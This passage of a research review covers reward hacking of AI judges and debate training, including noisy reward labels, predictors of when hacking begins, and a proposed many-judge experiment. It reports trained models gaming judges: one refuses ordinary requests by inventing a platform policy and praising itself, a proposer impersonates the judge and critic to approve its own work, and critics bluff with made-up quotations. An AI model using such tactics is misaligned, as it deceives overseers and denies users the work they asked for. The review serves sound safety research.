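Some of the comparisons used to train a reward model favor the worse answer. Aouad and colleagues studied this by adding noise to the preferences of a large reward model, which they treat as the truth. The noise was more likely to flip a label when the large model gave the two answers similar scores, and it flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels overall. For each size of reward model, the noisy and noise-free runs used the same comparisons in the same order.

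With noise, the peak true reward that selection could reach still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 95.1% of the variation in the peak, down from 99.2% without noise. These tests cover only the shape of the growth, not how much the noise lowered the peak or how far it moved the best n.

Their theory suggests what to expect. Let σ be the standard deviation of true reward, K the permitted KL divergence from the original model, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a question. The gain in true reward can then be at most

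σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This limit is the same with and without noise. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable grows similarly, but noisy labels multiply it by a constant that depends on the noise. Noise could therefore lower the peak without stopping it from growing as comparisons are added. Aouad and colleagues suspect the noisy fit was looser because noise takes more comparisons to average out.

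*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models tolerate noisy training labels well, although it measured only accuracy on a fixed test. Making half the training labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, from 84.3% to 75.7%.

Unlike repeat noise, label noise causes stable errors, because a reward model trained on noisy labels gives the same wrong score every time. If the mistakes happen to favor long answers, the reward model can learn that preference, and an optimizer can then exploit it. More comparisons make such a chance pattern less likely, but they don't remove a preference that the labelers share.

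### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a gold-standard judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues then trained three models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

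Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. The training judge's scores climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard scores eventually fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that, within a family of models, hacking develops faster against weaker judges.

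Gold-standard scores kept rising for models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rapidly. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the smaller judge and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for an essay about personal habits, it refused, saying that a platform policy banned writing essays. It added a line suggesting that the response was over, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

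Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs, so the judges' instructions already contained rules against them. This trick still worked on the gold-standard judge even after they rewrote the instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges answers on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama model's outputs over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

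The small judge and the gold-standard judge therefore shared an error, and the gold-standard scores showed no sign that hacking had begun. A person checking whether the model did what users asked would have seen it fail, probably around when its scores began to rise quickly.

Before training the models, Liu and colleagues had measured how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge, using Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples.

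| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Did gold-standard scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, given a rubric for each request | 0.897 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 0.859 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 0.893 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned without its examples | 0.851 | Yes |
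| 8B, reasoning learned without its examples | 0.860 | Yes |

Agreement with the gold standard did not predict which judges would lead to visible hacking. The 4B judge that learned from the gold standard's reasoning agreed with it less than either 14B judge did, yet only the 14B judges led to visible hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning made the small judges more effective. The small judges may also have learned the gold standard's blind spots, in which case a model that learned to fool a small judge would also fool the gold standard.

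### Which measurements came before optimization

Liu and colleagues measured agreement before training, so their figures were a fair test of prediction. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared judge quality with training results, but it measured quality on answers collected during training. Its judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from.

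Repeatability did not consistently predict which judges would produce better models. Ratings were usually more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts, and they usually led to better models. But judges that gave a verdict with no explanation were the most repeatable, and they produced the best model in only three of 16 comparisons. Judges that gave a verdict and then explained it produced the best model in 12. Many of the differences were small, and the final scores came from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge that Liu and colleagues' model had fooled.

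Other researchers predict hacking from how training unfolds. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems where the answers were checked by a program with loopholes, not by an AI judge. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. The onset also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it differed between repeats of the same run.

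Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator requires earlier runs in which the developer can detect hacking, which is hard when a judge has blind spots.

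*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses an index, measured during training, that is meant to capture how far a model has internalized a flawed reward. The index passed a warning level near step 124 on average, about 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25%.

| Measurement | When | What it requires | How well it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail statistic (Gui and colleagues) | Before choosing n | Correct answers | Identified where a cap on n would help |
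| Rank accuracy (Gui and colleagues) | Before choosing n | Correct answers | About as well as the tail statistic |
| Within-question correlation (Landesberg) | On the same answers as the selection | Reference scores | Close to the share of possible gain, except in a small pilot |
| Spread of repeated scores (Landesberg) | Before selecting | Repeat calls only | Weakly |
| Agreement with a stronger judge (Liu and colleagues) | Before training | A stronger judge | Did not separate the outcomes |
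| Repeatability (Zhang and colleagues) | On answers collected during training | Repeat calls only | Inconsistently |
| Simulation from smaller runs (Deng and colleagues) | Before the main run | Earlier runs and a way to detect hacking | Median onset to within about 11% |
| Index of reward internalization (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*) | During training | Access to the model as it trains | About 40 steps of warning |

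The measurements that best predicted failure in best-of-n selection all required correct answers or reference scores. Failure is also easier to predict before best-of-n than before training. Best-of-n chooses from answers the original model already writes, so a labeled sample can contain the same mistakes that selection will exploit, while training can produce answers the original model would almost never write. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary responses to ordinary requests, and a judge could score all of those correctly and still reward a refusal that cites an invented policy.

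## What happens to judges when debaters are optimized

In a debate, both the proposer and the critic can learn what sways the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training experiment, found that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points with debate training, while training a lone advocate brought no such gain. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of which were wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

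Four experiments from 2026 examine what happens as debaters get better at winning, a question that studies of unoptimized debates, such as the one by Elasky and colleagues, do not answer. In all four, the proposer chooses its answer. Two experiments search through possible moves without training the debaters, and the other two use reinforcement learning.

### Image debates with adjustable players

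An August 2026 experiment extended the image game that Irving and colleagues played in 2018. The judge, a small image classifier, sees 4 of an image's 36 cells and assigns the image to one of ten classes. In consultancy, the proposer names a class and reveals all four cells. In debate, the proposer reveals only two, and the critic reveals the other two to lower the judge's confidence in the named class. The experimenters trained the judge on randomly chosen cells and then froze it.

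A program chooses the players' moves by looking up the judge's response to all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, so no player is a trained model. To vary the players' strength, the experimenters used quantilization, in which a player ranks its options and picks one at random from the top k. A player is perfect when k is 1 and reveals cells at random when k is at its maximum. The proposer always names the class that does best on average under the evidence it expects, so the weakest proposer names the class that the judge favors on average over all sets of cells. On handwritten digits, that class is correct 93.5% of the time, while the judge is right 60.6% of the time from one random set of cells.

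The next table shows how often the proposer named the correct class. The altered images no longer have simple statistical differences between the classes, which makes the judge easier to fool.

| Images | Weakest players | Strongest proposer, no critic | Strongest proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
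| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points as the proposer grew stronger, while debate stayed within about four points of where it started. But debate with stronger players hardly improved on debate with the weakest ones. Even with two equally strong players at the best strength for each set of images, debate beat the average over random evidence by less than one point on four of the six sets and by 2.9 points at most. The experimenters suspect that the critic mainly keeps the proposer away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. Averaging over random evidence does much the same without a critic.

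As the proposer got stronger, the judge's accuracy rose and then fell on five of the six sets, peaking 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. In consultancy on the altered digits, for example, the judge classified 58% of the images correctly when the cells were random, 79% when the proposer was fairly strong and 72% at full strength, while the accuracy of the proposer's claims fell almost continuously. A developer who tracked only the judge's verdicts would have seen them improve for most of the proposer's progress to full strength.

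Strengthening only the critic also made the two measures diverge. The proposer's claims became slightly more accurate in nearly every case, but the judge classified fewer images correctly because the critic was better at choosing confusing cells.

The results changed when the experimenters let the judge learn, adjusting it towards the true classes after each batch of games. It therefore learned from evidence that the players had selected to influence it. The experimenters also showed it the class the proposer had named. On the altered clothing images, accuracy under consultancy was 75.5%, compared with 50.6% when the frozen judge faced the strongest proposer. Accuracy under two-turn debate was between 75.4% and 76.2%, depending on the scoring rule. Splitting the same debate into four turns lowered accuracy by about 9 to 10 points, and the experimenters found no clear explanation for this.

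The trained judge had mostly learned to believe the proposer, but it still penalized some false claims that the cells exposed. Part of the recovery may have come from weaker opponents, because the players searched only 1,296 sets of cells in these games. Training the judge this way also requires the true classes, which developers don't have for the tasks where they most need debate.

Images are also unusually easy for the weakest players, because four random cells often give some idea of what a picture shows. Four random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about its plot, so on tasks like that, averaging over random evidence may be a poor substitute for a critic.

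### Searching for the best answer and the harshest critique

Arcadia Alignment ran a similar search with language models. It used 28 questions from programming contests, visual puzzles and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered each one correctly at most 60% of the time. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals of every critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate with a single "yes" or "no". The judge's score was its probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

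With the whole pool scored, Arcadia could calculate the effect of best-of-n without drawing new samples. In a pool of N answers, the one ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above this answer, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. In a pool of 50, the top answer is selected 2% of the time for n = 1, 18% for n = 10 and 33% for n = 20.

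In Arcadia's debates, the critic draws m critiques of an answer and keeps the one that leaves the answer with the lowest score. The answer's value is its average score under this procedure, and the proposer picks the answer with the highest value from n candidates. Setting m to 1 gives an ordinary, unoptimized critic.

Optimizing the critic helps only if the critiques that most lower the judge's score tend to be true. In a hypothetical example, a wrong answer scores 0.9 after each of two critiques and 0.1 after a third, which finds the error. A correct answer scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57, but the correct answer has the higher minimum, 0.5 against 0.1, so a stronger critic that finds the harshest critiques might help the judge choose correctly. If the first answer were instead the correct one, and its third critique a bluff that fooled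 the judge, the scores would be the same and comparing the minimums would select the wrong answer.

Selecting answers against the lone judge lowered accuracy on both the programming questions and the proofs. Adding an unoptimized critic reduced this overfitting on both tasks, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. Optimizing the critic up to m = 10 made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, and optimizing the rebuttal had almost no further effect.

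Longer debates also give the judge more text to work with, and the extra computation might help by itself. To test this, Arcadia let a proposer think alone for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs.

The null result for the critic is weaker than it may look, because a small benefit would have been hard to detect. As m grows, the calculation depends on fewer critiques, so its uncertainty grows. Adding an ordinary critic had also brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some tasks, which left little room for a better critic to help. On five of the ten programming questions, optimizing the critic helped because the strongest critiques gave an input on which the program failed. On another question, no critique gave such an input, and optimizing the critic hurt.

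A critique can persuade the judge to reject a wrong answer for an invalid reason. In one case, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique found no case where the formula failed, and the judge put the answer's chance of being correct at 59%. The strongest critique tested the formula on a network with a center and two neighbors, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula gives 6 steps for this network and the critique calculated 4, but the true number is 5, because reaching the first neighbor takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average.

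A follow-up posted in the comments on Arcadia's report compared two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy, while picking the harshest one added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. In generalizability theory's terms, the critique is another facet. The score varies with which critique the answer happens to draw, and averaging over m critiques divides that variance by m. Picking the harshest of m critiques gives the critic m chances to find something that sways the judge, whether or not it is true.

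### Critics that learn to attack everything

Wells and colleagues trained both debaters with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged the debates. In the shorter version, the critic responded once to the proposed solution. In the longer version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied once more. For comparison, they also trained one proposer without a critic and another on the correct answers.

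The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended with accuracy between that of the lone proposer and that of the proposer trained on correct answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the runs no longer differed clearly in accuracy. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so a critic could hardly improve its verdicts.

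In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger Qwen judge also rejected more correct solutions as training went on, but the increase was slower and smaller.

The transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, even when it had found no error. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

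Both habits follow from the debate's rules. The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so it has no incentive to concede. It also speaks last. Wells and colleagues consider this a flaw in the format and expect similar behavior with other models and tasks.

Their evidence that debate improves accuracy is limited. The published curves come from one random seed, and they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the lone proposer. They also had no run with a fixed critic, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from training the critic and how much from having one. The verdicts worsened with both judges, so that result is less likely to be an accident of one run.

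### A frozen judge and short critiques

Kenton and colleagues got a more favorable result with a similar game. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a frozen copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy but soon exceeded it. The critic responded once, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run, and the reward was the share of eight votes.

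| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 |
| Correct answers | 0.773 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (0.021 out of 0.047), an absolute gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they admit that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although most of the variation comes from how hard the problem is. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and includes only one run on correct answers.

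They consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the judge's score kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak for many more steps. The Matthews correlation between verdicts and correctness fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

The number of steps somewhat exaggerates the difference. For stability, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Each step of debate training therefore put less pressure on the proposer than a step of training against the judge alone. That could explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but it doesn't explain the higher peak.

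The lone proposer used crude tricks. It claimed authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem itself faulty. It also posed as the judge or an absent critic and wrote comments approving its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation less than a third of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

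In one such solution, the proposer counted the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch and answered 128. It added made-up remarks in which the critic and the judge praised the logic. The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because the last letter can arrive at different points in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch.

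The proposer did not develop the same habits when a critic was present, although it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that no real numbers satisfy that condition, and the judge rejected the answer after checking this. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic invented an objection about a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

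Hacking the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers, reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller with an AI judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematics requires knowledge specific to each problem.

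Tricks that carry over between problems may also explain why Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia found an ordinary critic sufficient, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one. A proposer in training meets the same frozen critic thousands of times and could learn what that critic overlooks. In Arcadia's search, the proposer can't carry such lessons from one question to the next.

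### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge to see how much a judge depends on the debate. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then compared the lone proposer, the ordinary debate and a debate in which the proposer could answer the critique.

The lone proposer hacked the weakened judge sooner than the normal one. Adding the critic slowed the decline in the judge's verdicts, and adding the rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in the ordinary debate with the normal judge. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already holding up.

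The debaters behaved worse than these curves suggest. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. In the two-turn debate, the judge often accepted these claims. The proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttal, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read both sides.

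The weakened judge with a rebuttal started with a lower correlation between verdicts and correctness than the normal judge without one. The two correlations then declined at a similar rate, and the proposer reached similar accuracy in both debates. Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest that how fast the correlation declines may matter more than its level, although a lower level does slow learning.

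This fits the distinction between random judge errors, which mostly slow training, and errors that debaters can learn to exploit. A falling correlation means that the debaters are finding judge mistakes they can trigger repeatedly. The evidence for this interpretation is thin because it comes from comparing a few curves on one set of problems.

### Keeping the critic honest

Word limits were essential to these results. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that in trial runs without them, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the judge always sides with the critic, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it.

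The prompt stated the word limit, and a penalty grew with the number of words over it. The critic's private reasoning had no limit. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training with current models by default produces a critic that hacks the judge.

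Asking the critic to be honest had little lasting effect. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later, the reward had overridden the prompt, and the critic rarely conceded and behaved just like one told to argue against every solution.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Part of the critic's difficulty was therefore in getting a weak judge to recognize the errors it found.

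*RLAC* (2025) does not rely on persuasion. Its critic names a specific test that the output should fail, and it earns a reward only if an external validator confirms the failure. A harsh critique of a correct program therefore earns nothing. But this requires a way to check the critic's claim, such as running the program, and many of the tasks that motivate debate have no such check.

Wells and colleagues propose smaller changes, such as a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or final statements that both sides write at the same time. They don't know whether such fixes would produce a sound format or only subtler tricks.

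### When verdicts and answers part ways

Wells and Kenton ran similar experiments, and in both a critic exploits the judge. One presents this as a warning and the other as a reason for cautious optimism, partly because their set-ups differ.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly solved at the start | Considerable room to improve |
| Length of critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
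| Last word | Critic | Critic, except with a rebuttal |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose throughout | Rose, then fell |
| Measure of verdicts | Share that are right | Correlation with correctness |

Kenton and colleagues stress the first row. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can win more often only by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. On harder problems, looking for real errors works better.

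The fourth row matters as much because even the lone proposer's accuracy never fell in the runs by Wells and colleagues. The critic therefore had no decline to prevent, and the most visible effect it could have on the judge was harm.

The two groups also measured different things. A judge's accuracy falls quickly when it rejects correct answers, but this doesn't necessarily do much damage to training, because what the proposer learns depends on how much more often correct answers win than wrong ones. In the following invented example, 80% of the answers are correct.

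| Situation | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts that are right | Matthews coefficient | Difference in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 90% | 40% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsh critic | 50% | 10% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Persuasive proposer | 95% | 90% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With the harsh critic, the judge does little better than chance, but correct answers still receive a much higher average reward than wrong ones, so the proposer does best by being right even if it usually loses. That would explain how accuracy kept rising while the Llama judge's verdicts worsened. With the persuasive proposer, the judge gets more verdicts right, but correct answers receive almost no more reward than wrong ones. The Matthews coefficient ranks the two situations correctly, so the decline that Wells and colleagues saw might have looked smaller on that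 measure.

The onset of judge hacking can therefore come at different times depending on the marker.

| Experiment | True accuracy of the proposer | Quality of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Images, consultancy, frozen judge | Falls almost from the start | Improves, then worsens near full strength |
| Wells and colleagues, longer debate, Llama judge | Keeps rising | Worsens sharply after about 50 steps |
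| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Rises, then falls | Worsens steadily |
| Kenton and colleagues, with critic | Rises, then levels off | Stays stable much longer |

True accuracy gave the earlier signal in the image game, but only the verdicts gave a signal in the runs by Wells and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues found a similar split between verdicts and accuracy when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic was still bluffing after training, and its bluffs made the verdicts worse, but the proposer's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as without those instructions.

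Worsening verdicts can still lead to worse answers if the critic wins often enough. In the invented example, the difference in reward shrank only from 0.50 to 0.40, but a critic that won every debate would reduce it to zero. The collapse in the runs without word limits suggests this can happen. Wells and colleagues describe runs of about a hundred steps, and their proposer's accuracy might have stalled if the critic had kept improving.

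Which onset matters also depends on what the developer intends to use. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. Even so, they disliked the critic's bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognize a catastrophic flaw. They also mention running full debates after training to catch a deployed model's bad behavior. The judge's verdicts would then decide which outputs are accepted, so a judge that had learned nothing while its critic learned to bluff would give poor protection even if the proposer's answers had improved.

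## Testing whether reliability predicts the onset of judge hacking

Suppose a developer measures the reliability of twenty candidate judges before optimizing against any of them. The test is whether these measurements predict how much optimization pressure each judge can take before hacking becomes measurable. This requires comparing judges, because a model that hacked one unreliable judge might have hacked a reliable one just as quickly.

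There are theoretical reasons to doubt that less reliable judges are hacked sooner. Repeat noise also slows the learning of tricks, so hacking might even begin after more training steps with a noisier judge. Judge-specific error should make hacking start earlier only if the error follows a pattern. Error shared across judges could make hacking start earlier while raising the reliability coefficient.

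The generalizability coefficient describes a whole panel because its debate-by-judge component is an average over the judges, so a study that compares judges needs a separate figure for each one. Suppose a judge gives a debate 0.9 and its average score is 0.6, while the panel gives that debate 0.55 and its average is 0.5. The judge rates the debate 0.3 above its own average and the panel rates it 0.05 above, so the judge's deviation is 0.25. With a large panel, one can estimate a judge's specific error by averaging its squared deviations over all debates and subtracting the judge's repeat noise divided by the number of calls.

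### The closest existing study

No published study seems to have tested the claim on debates, or with a generalizability coefficient as the predictor. The closest is *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges received one solution at a time, without the correct answer. The study ran 12 combinations of model and judge, two to four times each.

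The study set a threshold for each combination at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. It then tracked the false acceptance rate, FA, from its starting value FA₀ and calculated a "fooled fraction":

h = (FA − FA₀) / (1 − FA₀)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, h is 0.5. The onset is the first step at which h stays above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 for two consecutive windows of five steps. This definition uses only the judge's verdicts. The models' accuracy on new problems hardly rose with any judge, so it had no clear peak that could mark an onset.

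The judges' rank accuracy before training had a correlation of −0.69 with how deeply the models eventually fooled them, and 0.51 with the onset of hacking (95% interval −0.18 to 0.92). Judges with higher rank accuracy tended to be fooled less, but the interval for onset includes zero, so the study can't show that hacking started later for them.

It also screened eight other measurements on the first eight combinations. One of them, the share of the variance among scores for the same problem that correctness does not explain, comes close to the reliability that matters for selection. Hacking was deeper and began earlier when this share was larger, with correlations of 0.95 for depth and 0.83 for onset, compared with 0.76 and 0.64 for rank accuracy on the same combinations. This is the best evidence for the claim so far, but it comes from only four judges, and the measurement failed a check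 that left out the only Llama judge. The measurement also requires correct answers, which a pure reliability study does not.

A different measurement passed the screening and went on to a blind test with three new judges. It put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while rank accuracy got all three right. A random ordering would get all three right one time in six, so the test is weak evidence.

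The study is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that repeatable judges are safer. Each judge's score came from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" instead of a sampled verdict, so it gave the same solution practically the same score every time. All eight judges would have scored almost perfectly on a repeatability test, yet the typical onset of hacking varied from judge to judge, from step 13 to step 49 at the lower threshold.

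Other studies have tried to predict how good the optimized outputs will be, but not when hacking begins. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-n results across 113 reward models. Results in training also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same family. *R-Align* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of models trained against it, while a score that also included a check of the judge's reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from, and the comparison included judges trained in the same study to reason better.

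### An experiment with many judges

In a direct test, the judge is the unit of analysis. Ten thousand debates can measure one judge's reliability precisely, but they provide only one point on a graph of reliability against onset. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.84 with 12 independent judges and from about 0.16 to 0.73 with 30. Testing whether reliability predicts onset better than accuracy does would take even more judges.

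Testing thirty judges is feasible if the models are small. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used about 67 GPU-hours in total, so thirty judges with four runs each would take under 200 GPU-hours at that scale. Debates, and judges that reason before answering, would need much more compute. If the thirty judges are ten models with three prompts each, the analysis has to treat the versions of each model as a cluster, because they share many errors.

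The training runs for every judge should use the same starting model, problems, problem order, learning rate and number of debates per problem, because Deng and colleagues found that such settings also changed when judge hacking began.

The experimenters should then vary each kind of error separately. For repeat noise, they can use the same judge throughout and average one, two, four or eight of its votes. Raising the temperature also adds noise, but Cacioli found that it changes how well a judge discriminates, so changing the number of votes isolates repeat noise better.

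Judge-specific error is harder to isolate because two models differ in many ways, but researchers can plant it deliberately. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a code calculated from the question and answer fell within a fixed 35% of possible values. Its errors were perfectly repeatable but had no pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. A second grader could make as many errors but tie them to a visible feature of the answers, such as numbered lists. If the two graders have the same variance component but different onsets of hacking on new questions, something other than the component's size explains the difference.

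Another result from Yue and Vance suggests that this is likely. For a set of 750 training questions, they copied a judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on correct answers to twelve questions about the capitals of former states. The trained model refused to name 5% of the other former-state capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them. The twelve questions were only 1.6% of the training set, so changing their verdicts would barely change a reliability coefficient.

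To test the effect of shared error, experimenters can give every judge on a panel the same bias, such as a bonus for confident language. Reliability should stay the same or rise, while judge hacking should begin earlier. If that happens, no coefficient calculated from the judges' scores alone can safely predict when hacking will begin.

### Dating the onset

The onset rule has to be fixed before training because the choice of threshold can change the conclusion. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the larger model reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 against the strongest judge at about step 90, and the smaller one at about step 192. With a threshold of 0.3, the onsets were almost the same, at steps 45 and 49. The average fooled fraction against this judge never rose much above 0.4, so whether and when a run crossed 0.5 depended largely on chance.

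For debates, the experimenters need to date the onset of judge hacking both by true accuracy and by the judge's verdicts. They could set the verdict-based onset at the step where the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers falls below a set share of its starting value. They should also record false acceptances and false rejections separately, since false acceptances usually point to a persuasive proposer and false rejections to a critic that attacks everything.

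Some runs will end before hacking begins. Statisticians call such observations censored: the onset is known only to be later than the last step. Of the smaller model's four runs against the strongest judge, one crossed 0.5 at step 119, and the others ended at steps 150, 150 and 250 without crossing it. Dropping those three would give an onset of 119. Using their last steps as onsets, as Deng and colleagues do in their evaluation, would give a geometric mean of 161. The figure of 192 comes from a model that handles the censoring by maximizing

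product of f(t) over runs that crossed × product of (1 − F(T)) over runs that did not

Here f(t) is the probability density of an onset at step t, and 1 − F(T) is the probability that the onset comes after the run's last step, T. Reliability can enter the same model through the logarithm of the onset. For run i with judge j,

log t = a + b × reliability + c × accuracy + u_j + e_ij

The term u_j covers everything else that makes judge j's onset early or late. Without it, four runs with one judge would count as four judges. If b is 2, raising reliability by 0.1 at the same accuracy delays the onset by about 22%.

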